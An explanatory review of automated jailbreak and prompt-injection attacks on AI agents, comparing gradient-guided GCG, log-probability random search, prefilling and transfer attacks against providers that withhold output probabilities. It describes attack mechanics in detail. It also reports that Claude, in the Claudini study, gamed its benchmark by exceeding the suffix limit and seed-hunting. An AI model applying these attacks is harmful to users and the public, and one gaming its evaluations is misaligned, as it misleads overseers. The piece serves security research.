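# Automated jailbreak attacks on AI agents that withhold output probabilities

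## Agents, attacks and what an interface reveals

An automated jailbreak attack is a program that searches for an input that makes a language model do something its developer has forbidden. The program tries a wording, gets a response, changes the wording and tries again. Researchers first built such programs mainly to make chatbots produce forbidden text. They have since used them against AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as an email client or a bank's payment system, and reading what the tools return. A successful attack on an agent can make it send an email or transfer money.

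The best-known attack programs rely on numbers from inside the model, which many companies that sell access to models do not share. How much this hinders an attacker depends on what else the attacker can see.

### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These are the model's output probabilities. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Interfaces usually report the natural logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities or "logprobs", because the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Papers also discuss logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probabilities.

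Suppose an attacker asks for something forbidden in two different wordings and looks at how the reply is likely to begin. With invented numbers:

- Wording A: "Sorry" 0.95, "Sure" 0.02 (log-probability −3.91)
- Wording B: "Sorry" 0.94, "Sure" 0.03 (log-probability −3.51)

Suppose a jailbreak works 2% of the time with wording A and 3% of the time with wording B. An attacker who tries each once and sees only text will almost certainly get two refusals and learn nothing. If the interface also returns probabilities, the attacker can see that B is 50% more likely to work, keep it, and look for a better wording. Without them, the attacker could in principle estimate the same numbers by sending each wording repeatedly and counting the replies, but telling 2% from 3% this way takes roughly 3,800 calls per wording at the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power), compared with one call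 when probabilities are returned.

### The agent loop

Most agents run in a loop, which Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) describe in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The developer's system message gives the model its role and a list of tools, and the user adds a task. The model reasons about what to do, calls a tool with particular arguments, and reads the result. It then uses the result to decide what to do next, and the loop repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches some limit.

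Before the model reads any of this, software joins the system message, the user's request and every tool result into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each part starts. Only these markers separate the user's words from a stranger's email. Hofer and colleagues point out that the model's architecture adds no further barrier, since the same attention mechanism processes both.

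In one test case, a user asked an agent for the guest list of a networking event, and the agent called its calendar tool. The tool returned the event, but someone had inserted an instruction into the event's text to email a certain address. The agent, which ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, followed the instruction and sent the email.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections

The calendar attack was an indirect prompt injection: a third party plants instructions in outside content, and the agent reads and obeys them against its user's interest. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, trying to get the model to do what its training or rules forbid. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, draw the line by whose intent the attacker works against. A jailbreak goes against the intent of the model's designer, and the harm usually falls on the public.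 An injection goes against the intent of the user, who may lose private data, files or money. (There is also direct prompt injection, in which someone types input that overrides an application's system instructions. It sits close to jailbreaking, because the attacker again controls the user's side of the conversation.)

Jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in ways that matter for an automated search. A jailbreaker writes the whole request, while an injector controls a fragment of one tool result and has to compete with a legitimate task already under way. A jailbreaker usually wants a certain kind of text, and many different outputs will do, but an injector needs a specific function call with the correct arguments. On the other hand, the injected task may look harmless. Office agents routinely send emails, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not make it refuse an injected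 request to send one. To refuse it, the model has to recognize that the request didn't come from the user.

Research on agents covers both jailbreaks and injections, often with the same algorithms. Hofer and colleagues took two jailbreaking methods from other researchers and adapted them to injections. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and some to stop injections. But most research on automated attacks has concerned jailbreaks, according to Hofer and colleagues, and work on injections has relied on handwritten attacks and simple one-step settings such as summarising a document.

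### What an attacker gets to see

An attack program needs a way to tell which failed attempts are promising. The information it can use depends on its access to the target model, the model it is trying to break. Access can be divided into five levels, from most to least revealing. The names for these levels vary, and "black-box" in particular covers several quite different situations.

White-box access means access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which lets an attacker compute its gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen reply. Gradient-guided attacks use gradients to choose which tokens of a prompt to change. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Qwen or Gemma has white-box access to it, and can use every other kind of attack on it too.

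An attacker who can see output probabilities but not gradients can't tell in advance which change will help, but can score each change after trying it. This is enough for a random search, in which the attacker alters a few tokens at a time and keeps each change that makes the wanted reply more probable. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, call this type of attack "gray-box". Nasr and colleagues classify the same access as black-box, "with logits".

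With text-only access, an attacker sees what the model writes but not its output probabilities, and so needs another signal to guide the search. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) call this the most challenging and an increasingly common scenario for attackers in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*. One method is to have a second model grade the target's answers while an attacker model revises the prompt accordingly (search by language model). Another is to develop the attack on a different model, the source model, whose probabilities are visible. Zhang and colleagues add a third, which is to ask the target itself which of two prompts comes closer to the goal.

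When the target is an agent, the attacker may also see its tool calls, which can be more informative than its text. In Hofer and colleagues' language-model search, the attacker model received a numerical score, the agent's full reply and any tool calls after every attempt. An agent that sends an email to the wrong address has come much closer to the attacker's goal than one that ignores the instruction, and a search can use that difference to improve later attempts.

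Some attackers see only whether the attack succeeded. An attacker who emails a company's agent an order to forward a document knows it worked if the document arrives. If nothing arrives, the attacker can't tell whether the agent refused, tried but made a tool call with a wrong argument, or never opened the message because no user asked it to read the mail. The attacker can send many variants and keep the ones that succeed, or start from an attack that works on another model and vary it, but until one succeeds, they can't tell which variants came closer.

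At the lowest level, the attacker gets no feedback. Someone who hides instructions on a public web page, hoping that an agent will read them and delete a file, may never find out what happened. The attacker therefore has to prepare the text beforehand, and can write it by hand or reuse an attack developed on a source model. Because the user's request is unknown, the attacker will probably want a universal attack, a single text meant to work across many tasks.

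These levels are ordered by how much information they reveal, but more information does not automatically make a better attack. Nasr and colleagues could choose from all three higher levels, yet in 2025 they called gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly on text.

What an attacker can see also depends on their position, which is easy to forget when a paper describes a *model* as black-box. Two people attacking the same model can see very different things. A customer who calls it directly gets whatever the interface returns on every call, for as long as they can pay. Someone who plants an email gets no reply from the model, does not know what the user asked, and cannot read the system message. Hofer and colleagues treat part of this difference separately, by asking whether the attacker knows the exact user task and the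 state of the environment or has to prepare for a range of tasks.

The planter can see more by rehearsing the attack. They can buy access to the same model, build an agent like the victim's, send it the poisoned email and watch what happens, with the full view that any customer has. The rehearsal lacks the victim's own system message, tools, other emails and defences, except where the attacker can guess them. Studies tend to assume that the attacker knows these details. Hofer and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the agent's design, including its prompt templates and tools, following an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. In their language-model search, the model that grades each attempt is also given the user's task and the agent's actual response. Such results apply to an attacker who has rehearsed well, so they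 are a reasonable basis for testing a defence but probably overstate what a stranger with an email account would manage.

### What the leading interfaces return in late 2026

Providers decide which of these levels a paying customer starts from, and for the strongest models the main ones now mostly withhold output probabilities.

OpenAI still offers log-probabilities, but only when a model's reasoning is switched off. The reference for its Responses API, the interface it recommends for tool-using applications, lists them as optional data that developers can request with the model's messages. But in *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, OpenAI tells developers to remove every log-probability setting unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so they return no log-probabilities.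 Developers can still get them from the cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, though most people would not want to run an agent without reasoning on a hard task. OpenAI gives no reason for the restriction in the guide.

Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. Anthropic gives no reason there. It points developers to its native interface for several other missing features, such as prompt caching, but not for this one. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used the Claude API as their example of a provider that deliberately minimises what it exposes, though that motive is their interpretation. The layer also omits the model's reasoning, which the native interface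 can return as a summary.

Google offered log-probabilities for its Gemini models and later withdrew them from the 3.X models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced them in July 2025 on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, as a way for developers to see why a model had chosen one word over another. Later, users of the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews began to get an error saying that the model did not support log-probabilities. One reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug or a decision. The answer was that the system was working as intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". This two-line forum reply is weak evidence of company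 policy, but it is consistent with the error message. Users disagree about whether the older Gemini 2.5 models still return log-probabilities, but this hardly matters to new users because Google (2026) has limited those models to people who had already used them.

There is no direct statement about whether Gemini 4, which Google began releasing in October 2026, returns log-probabilities. In its guide to moving applications to the new models, Google Cloud tells developers to remove temperature (which controls how randomly tokens are chosen) and several related controls, but does not mention log-probabilities. The interface is a better clue. According to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*, new agent features will appear only in the Interactions API, and the developer who opened the thread *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions"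 API (GenerationConfig_2)* found no fields for log-probabilities in that API.

None of the three companies cites security on its pages as the reason for withholding probabilities, and the effect on attackers is uneven. Someone attacking an agent built on GPT-6 Astra or Claude has at most text and tool calls to work from, while someone attacking an agent built on an open-weight model can download the model and start with its gradients. Customers of a finished product can see no more than the provider's interface returns, and they may see less. For example, a company that builds a travel assistant on a model that returns probabilities doesn't have to pass them on.

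### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Comparing attacks across these levels requires a common set of tasks. For agents, several of the studies use AgentDojo, a simulated environment with four domains: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; a bank; a travel-booking service; and a Slack-style messaging system. As Hofer and colleagues describe it, AgentDojo pairs ordinary user tasks, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader, with malicious ones, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. It has more than 900 such pairs. The attacker's text goes into marked places in realistic content where a stranger's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file.

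AgentDojo is useful because it judges an attack by its effect on the simulated world. After the agent finishes, a short program checks that world's state to see whether the email was sent or the money left the account. An agent that says it will transfer the funds but gets the account number wrong does not count as hijacked. AgentDojo also runs each malicious task on its own, as if the user had requested it, to see whether the agent is capable of it. Without that check, an agent too weak to use its own banking tool would look secure.

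Studies that use AgentDojo do not necessarily run the same test. Hofer and colleagues used 80 task pairs from it, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it into 56 samples of their own. AgentDojo also measures only injections. For jailbreaks there is usually no world state to inspect, so another model judges the response. Park and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to judge whether each response amounted to a jailbreak.

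The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. An attack that works in 5% of single tries will succeed at least once in four independent tries about 19% of the time, and the second figure matters more to an attacker who is willing to keep trying. Hofer and colleagues report both kinds. Against GPT-5, a 2025 model, their language-model search had a success rate of about 5%, and a rate of 30% when they counted a task pair as broken if any of four independent attempts worked. With a 5% success rate per attempt, four attempts could break at most 20% of task pairs, so the two figures cannot be tallies of the same attempts, and anyone quoting one should specify which it is.

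The success rate also depends as much on the attack as on the agent. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested two defences on AgentDojo. One puts special delimiters in the text to help the model tell trusted words from untrusted ones, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. The benchmark's ready-made attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but an adaptive attack, tuned against the system under test, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

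Changing the system message alone can change an attack's success rate. Park and colleagues prepared jailbreaks against seven open models from 2023 and 2024, then changed only the system message, giving the model one of five personalities unrelated to safety. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than the default setting did. The largest change was for an attack on Llama-2-7B that uses log-probabilities, whose success rate rose from 2% to 58%. A different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% under one of the personalities. These are small, old chat models, and current ones may not show changes as large. But a deployed agent nearly always has a system message describing its role, so a success rate measured on the bare model may be a poor guide to the agent built on it.

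## How attacks use gradients and output probabilities

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient-guided attack. GCG searches for a suffix, a short string that makes a chatbot comply with a forbidden request when the attacker adds it to the end of the request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish to a human reader.

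### The target reply and the loss

A program can only search for something it can score, and a harmful answer is hard to score when the attacker doesn't have it yet. GCG therefore scores the opening of the reply. The attacker picks a target opening that agrees to the request and restates it, such as "Sure, here is how to…", and the program searches for a suffix that makes this opening likely. A model that has written those words often continues with the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues point out that the restatement matters. If the target were just "Sure", the search might find a suffix that changes the subject, such as one that asks the model to forget the question and tell a joke, since that reply may also begin with "Sure".

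The score is the negative log-probability of the target reply, which papers call the loss. Let x be everything the model reads, including the request and the suffix, and let y₁ … yₘ be the tokens of the target reply. Then:

L(x) = −log p(y₁ … yₘ | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)]

A loss of 4.6 means the model would give the target reply about 1% of the time, 2.3 means 10%, and 0 means 100%. The attacker can change only the suffix and wants the one with the lowest loss.

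### The shortlist and the choice

A 20-token suffix and Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 640,000 one-token changes. That is too many to test at every step, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which to try.

Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, its embedding. Tokens come in whole units, but the loss varies smoothly with the numbers in the embeddings, so it has a slope. One backward pass through the model gives that slope, gᵢ, at every suffix position i. The program can then estimate what would happen if a token v replaced the current token xᵢ:

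predicted change in loss ≈ gᵢ · (e(v) − e(xᵢ))

Here e(v) is the embedding of v, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. This is cheap enough to do for the whole vocabulary at all 20 positions. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one step of GCG then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest predicted fall in loss, which gives 5,120 possible swaps in all.
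3. Draw 512 of those swaps at random and make 512 copies of the suffix, each with one swap.
4. Run the model on every copy and compute its true loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again from there.

The attack ran for 500 steps. At each step, the program keeps the best of the 512 modified copies of the suffix, even if that copy is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

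AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, works almost the same way as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. This restriction made it much less successful. When the task was to make Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, produce an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

When GCG optimized a separate suffix for each ordinary forbidden request, it succeeded on 99 of 100 requests with Vicuna and 56 of 100 with Llama-2, counting any real attempt to comply as a success. Zou and colleagues also built a universal version, which adds up the losses and gradients over 25 requests to find a single suffix that works on all of them. On Llama-2, that suffix worked on 84 of 100 new requests, more than the suffixes optimized for individual requests. Some suffixes also worked on models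 they weren't optimized on, which is largely why the paper became famous.

### A step with three tokens

The gradient gives a linear estimate of how the loss changes, but the true loss is not linear. In an invented example, suppose the current suffix has a loss of 2.30 and the program is considering three replacements for one of its tokens. For simplicity, each embedding has two numbers, and the gradient at this position is (−0.5, −0.2).

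| Replacement | e(v) − e(xᵢ) | Predicted loss | True loss | Chance of target reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (1.6, 0.5) | 1.40 | 2.60 | 7% |
| Token B | (0.8, 0.5) | 1.80 | 2.10 | 12% |
| Token C | (0.2, 0.5) | 2.10 | 1.70 | 18% |

For token A, the predicted change is (−0.5 × 1.6) + (−0.2 × 0.5) = −0.9, which would lower the loss to 1.40. The gradient's ranking puts A first and C last, the reverse of the true order. A program that relied on the gradient alone would pick A, and the chance of the target reply would fall from 10% to 7%. GCG runs the model on all three tokens and keeps C.

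The gradient is only used to propose candidates, so it doesn't have to be very accurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) even replaces it with a predicted gradient, which can be inexact because the attack still uses the true loss to choose among the candidates.

In practice the ranking is about as poor as in the example. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the predicted and true rankings of the shortlisted tokens. Agreement was 0.044, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Their explanation is that the slope is accurate only near the current token, and many candidates are far away. When they added a penalty for distance, agreement rose to 0.285. The same penalty works in the example. The three tokens lie 1.68, 0.94 and 0.54 away from the current one, and adding those distances to the predicted changes puts C first. *ADAPT* (2026), which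 uses similar searches to find text that activates particular parts of a model, also reports that the swaps that lowered the loss were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking.

### What a run costs

An attack that runs 500 steps of 512 evaluations each uses 256,000 evaluations to produce one suffix, usually for one request. The gradient accounts for less than 1% of the computation in each of these steps, based on the estimate in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) that computing it is equivalent to about three ordinary runs of the model, including overheads.

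Someone who has downloaded the model can run 256,000 evaluations without much difficulty. A run of this size on Llama-2-7B took Li and colleagues 49 minutes.

Running GCG on someone else's model would mean paying for every token, even if the interface returned everything GCG needs. A chat request with its suffix is roughly 100 tokens, so a run would send about 26 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million, that is $128, which is expensive for one jailbreak but affordable. An agent reads far more on each call. If its system message, tool descriptions and documents came to 10,000 tokens, the same run would cost $12,800 before any discount for repeated text. At one call per second, the run would take three days.

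The bigger problem is probably the risk of detection. In a jailbreak, each of those calls repeats the same forbidden request, followed by a slightly different line of gibberish. A provider that suspended accounts after 100 such requests would stop the attacker before the end of the first step.

Li and colleagues reduced the computation by cutting the batch from 512 to 64, though the attack still needed 32,000 evaluations in total. With their better shortlist, this smaller version matched the full one on Llama-2-7B (66.0% against 65.5%). Ehghaghi and colleagues compared attacks by the computation each needed to succeed on half of a set of requests. Against Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations, PAIR, which uses a language model to search, needed 39 trillion, and a set of stock templates needed 23 trillion. They allowed each attack only ten steps and gave GCG 128 candidates per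 step, so the comparison shows which attacks start succeeding with little computation but is weak evidence of which is strongest after a full run.

### Random search on log-probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used no gradients. Their program starts with a 25-token suffix and changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position. It keeps the change if the log-probability of "Sure" as the first token of the reply goes up, and otherwise returns to the previous suffix. It repeats this up to 10,000 times, with up to ten restarts.

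The program tracks a single token because interfaces return log-probabilities only for the next token at each point in the model's actual reply. These show how likely the reply is to begin with "Sure", but they show how likely "here" is to follow "Sure" only if the model actually writes "Sure" first. A list of the 20 most likely tokens, which OpenAI's interface offered at the time, is usually enough to track the token.

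A suffix could still produce "Sure" and then a joke, as Zou and colleagues warned, but the rest of the prompt probably prevents this. The researchers wrote a template by hand, refining its rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It prescribes the form of the reply, and the attacker inserts the request and the suffix. The search went better when it started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request, which the researchers call self-transfer. The table gives the share of 50 forbidden requests that succeeded, as judged by GPT-4.

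| Target model (2023–24) | Template alone | With random search | With self-transfer too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |

The search clearly helps, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and R2D2, a person's choice of template mattered more. The template alone jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo every time. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed, and adding the search barely helped. A rewritten template reached a 72% success rate by itself, and adding search and self-transfer raised it to 100%. R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG, resisted most attacks that used the usual request followed by a suffix (12% succeeded), but a template built around a worked example succeeded 90% of the time, or 100% with search.

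The scores can also be noisy. The researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, using every setting that should remove randomness, and the log-probabilities still varied. An apparent improvement may therefore be due to chance, but the search still mostly worked.

### Taking the signals away

Without gradients, GCG can't build its shortlist of swaps (steps 1 and 2). The other steps still work, since the program can pick swaps at random and compute their true losses. Random search attacks are unaffected because they don't use gradients.

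Two comparisons disagree on how much worse a random shortlist is. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) tested random swaps against GCG on Llama-2-7B, with about 250,000 evaluations each and no template. Random swaps succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference well within the margin of error. *Claudini* (2026), which is mainly about an AI agent that designs attacks, also compares more than 30 existing algorithms at equal compute. In that comparison GCG did much better, with an average loss of 4.4, while Nurlanov and colleagues' method averaged 13.0.

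The most likely explanation is the difference in target text. *Claudini*'s comparison required the model to produce ten randomly drawn tokens. Many different suffixes will probably get a model to say "Sure", so random changes find one fairly quickly. Very few will produce a particular random string, so the gradient helps much more in that case. An agent's tool call, with its fixed format and exact arguments, could resemble either case.

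Without probabilities, GCG can't compute the true losses in step 4, and random search can't determine whether a change has helped. Both can still produce variants, but they can't rank the ones that fail. Estimating the probabilities by repetition is impractical. At the earlier example's 3,800 calls per wording, a search of 10,000 iterations needs 38 million calls. It would need far more early on, when the chance may be one in a million.

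Anthropic's Claude models also returned no log-probabilities in 2024, so Andriushchenko and colleagues used two attacks that need no score from the target. One reused suffixes from GPT-4. The other used prefilling, a feature that let customers write the first words of the model's reply. GCG uses 256,000 evaluations to search for a prompt that makes a model open with agreement, but prefilling let the attacker type that opening directly. Combining a prompt template with prefilling succeeded on all 50 requests for every Claude 3 model they tried, without any search. Withholding probabilities therefore blocks one kind of attack, but an unrelated feature of the same interface may allow another.

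Providers can also close such gaps. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models depended on a setting that raises or lowers the odds of chosen tokens. Both stopped working when OpenAI changed the setting so that it no longer affected the reported log-probabilities.

### How well GCG has held up

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GCG on three newer open models and measured success in two ways. The traditional check counts a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". The stricter check asks GPT-4o whether the reply is harmful. The success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93% by the phrase check and 63% by GPT-4o's judgment. On Llama-3.2-1B it was 69% and 40%. For GPT-OSS-20B, which seldom uses stock refusals, they used only GPT-4o's judgment, and the success rate was 4%, or 12% for requests to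 write harmful code.

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better. They may be right, but this comparison can't establish it, because the three models come from different companies, with different training, and GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. The attack also ran for only 200 steps of 100 candidates each, 8% of the original GCG's total candidates.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran a cleaner test on three sizes of the same Qwen2.5 model. After ten steps, GCG had succeeded on 99% of requests with the 0.5-billion-parameter version, 81% with the 3-billion one and 73% with the 7-billion one, so larger models do seem somewhat harder to attack. Reaching 50% success took twenty times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, mostly because a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computation to run.

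Newer models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In tests added in 2026, Li and colleagues ran GCG with the small batch of 64 and scored 78% on Qwen3.5-4B, released that February, compared with 58% on Llama-2-7B, released in 2023. Their scoring is generous because it averages graded ratings and takes the best of ten suffixes for each request, but they scored both models the same way.

Part of the difference between the phrase check and the judge comes from GCG's target, which is an agreeable opening. A model can write that opening and then refuse anyway, or follow it with something harmless. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore changed the loss to penalise refusals after the opening. It reported 100% success on Llama-2-7B, against 54% for GCG. When Li and colleagues gave both attacks the same small batch, the gap shrank to 69% against 58%. Results from the paper that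 introduces an attack deserve some suspicion, especially when the older attack is the baseline.

Nurlanov and colleagues changed both the search for suffixes and how the attacker chooses among them. During the search, a stricter loss makes the program get the first words of the target reply right before it works on later ones. Afterwards, a judge filters a varied sample of all the suffixes from the search, and the attacker tries several of them on the target. Together these changes raised success on Llama-2-7B from 42% to 80%. Success was still 77% without the stricter loss, so most of the gain came from choosing better among the suffixes the search had already found. On that model, better selection raised success by much more than the three-point difference between gradients and random swaps.

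GCG can still be dangerous. Despite their doubts about gradient-based attacks, Nasr and colleagues used one to reach a 96% success rate against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective prompt. GCG's results appear to depend heavily on budget, judge and tuning, so a low success rate from a short run with default settings is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Claudini: an AI agent that designs the attack

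*Claudini*, first released in March 2026, automates the tuning of attack algorithms. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, working in the coding tool Claude Code, a library of 33 published attack algorithms, their results, and a script that tests any new algorithm with a fixed amount of computation. Claude read the results, wrote a new algorithm, submitted it to run on a cluster, checked the loss and tried again, about a hundred times in a typical run. Claude's programs, which were of the GCG type, searched for the attack suffixes, so Claude did not write attack text itself.

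In the first experiment, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks whether messages break a safety policy. An attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful message as safe. Claude developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm succeeded on 19 of the 40, while the best algorithms from two independent Claude runs succeeded on 30 and 32.

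In the second experiment, Claude worked only on the random-token task, using three small models, and never saw a real attack. The researchers then used its best algorithm to create injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist them. Claude's algorithm succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm succeeded in 82%, even after 100 rounds of automatic tuning for each candidate. However, the attacker's goal was only to make the model print one fixed word, which is much easier to specify than a chain of tool calls.

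Across five models on the random-token task, Claude's two best algorithms had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned competing method. On Llama-2-7B, however, both did slightly worse than plain, untuned GCG.

Most of Claude's gains came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Its few new ideas were mainly ways to restart progress when a search got stuck. Without the library, starting with only GCG and an internet connection, it reached a best loss of 2.12 on one model, compared with 0.12 with the library. Late in one run, it also began to game the test by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for lucky random seeds and starting from earlier winning suffixes. These tricks sharply lowered its reported training loss but did not help on requests it had not seen. A person therefore still had to watch the process, and the held-out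 tests were essential.

For agents that withhold probabilities, the main limitation of this work is that it all assumes access to the target's weights and gradients. The algorithms therefore can't run directly against GPT-6 Astra or Claude through their ordinary interfaces. Having an agent improve the attack program requires less access. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks, and three judge models score the targets' replies, so the method needs only text from the targets.

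## Carrying an attack from an open model to a closed one

An attacker who can't get probabilities from a closed model (the target) can search for a suffix on an open model (the source) and send the finished text to the target. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that a suffix that makes the source comply also makes the target comply.

Transfer avoids most of the drawbacks of attacking a closed model directly. The attacker runs the hundreds of thousands of evaluations on their own hardware, where no provider can notice them, and may need to send the target only one message per forbidden request. An attacker with a universal suffix also runs the search only once. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such search took about 12 hours on two data-centre GPUs.

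### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes with the universal version of GCG, adding up the losses over 25 requests and several source models. The program added each new request only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones. Two suffixes came from Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, with different random seeds, and the third came from those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. The researchers then tried the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

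| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request, asking for a reply that starts with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
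| At least one of these four prompts works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

People usually quote the last row, which gives the success rate for an attacker willing to send four messages, not for a single suffix. Of the single-suffix rows, one reports the better of two suffixes and the other reports a single run, so neither is an average. A typical Vicuna suffix would probably succeed less than 34% of the time on GPT-4.

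The PaLM-2 results use a looser standard for success than the others. The model's replies varied between calls, so the researchers generated eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The 66% success rate is therefore based on up to 32 replies per request.

Sending all four prompts helped less on GPT-4 than their separate rates suggest. If the prompts had succeeded independently, the three with rates in the table would together have succeeded on about 65% of the requests. All four together succeeded on 47%, so they tended to fail on the same requests. Joining the suffixes also backfired on GPT-4, which often couldn't understand the long string and asked the user what it meant.

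### Later tests

Doubts about how well GCG suffixes transfer appeared within months. Zhang, Guo and colleagues used the same four source models to make a new suffix and tested it on four open models with 520 requests. On Vicuna-7B, one of the source models, a judge model classified 77% of the replies as harmful. The rates were 21%, 41% and 50% on the three models that the search hadn't used, and the researchers concluded that GCG does not transfer strongly.

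They also counted replies that contained no stock refusal phrase. Two of the three new models scored 95% on this measure, compared with 73% for Vicuna. So the suffix stopped those models from refusing, but it often failed to get a harmful answer. In one case the suffix contained words about a programming language, and the model wrote a harmless tutorial script instead of the hacking tool in the request. These results come from only one suffix, and the judge was one of the four models under test. But two more suffixes, designed to extract phone numbers and email addresses, showed a similar drop, from 97% on Vicuna to between 13% and 48% on other models.

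Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, nearly repeated the commercial test. They again used the four source models to make one universal suffix, and tried it on 50 requests. It succeeded on 6% of them with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 12% with the January 2024 version, and none with GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had reported 47% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Several things may explain the gap. Liao and Sun used later versions of the models, and OpenAI had seen the original results before publication. They also required several judges to agree that a reply was harmful, whereas Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply. And some suffixes work much better than others, so one run per study is weak evidence.

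Luo and Han (2026) ran the most recent re-test in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They tested every transferred attack on 100 requests, with 15 calls per request, and counted a success if any call worked. The attacks included GCG; AmpleGCG, Liao and Sun's suffix generator; I-GCG, a refinement of GCG; and DSN, which penalises refusals during the search (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025, *Don't Say No*). The last one combines a suffix with the handwritten template of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

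| Attack (% of requests broken in 15 calls) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| DSN | 94 | 13 | 2 |
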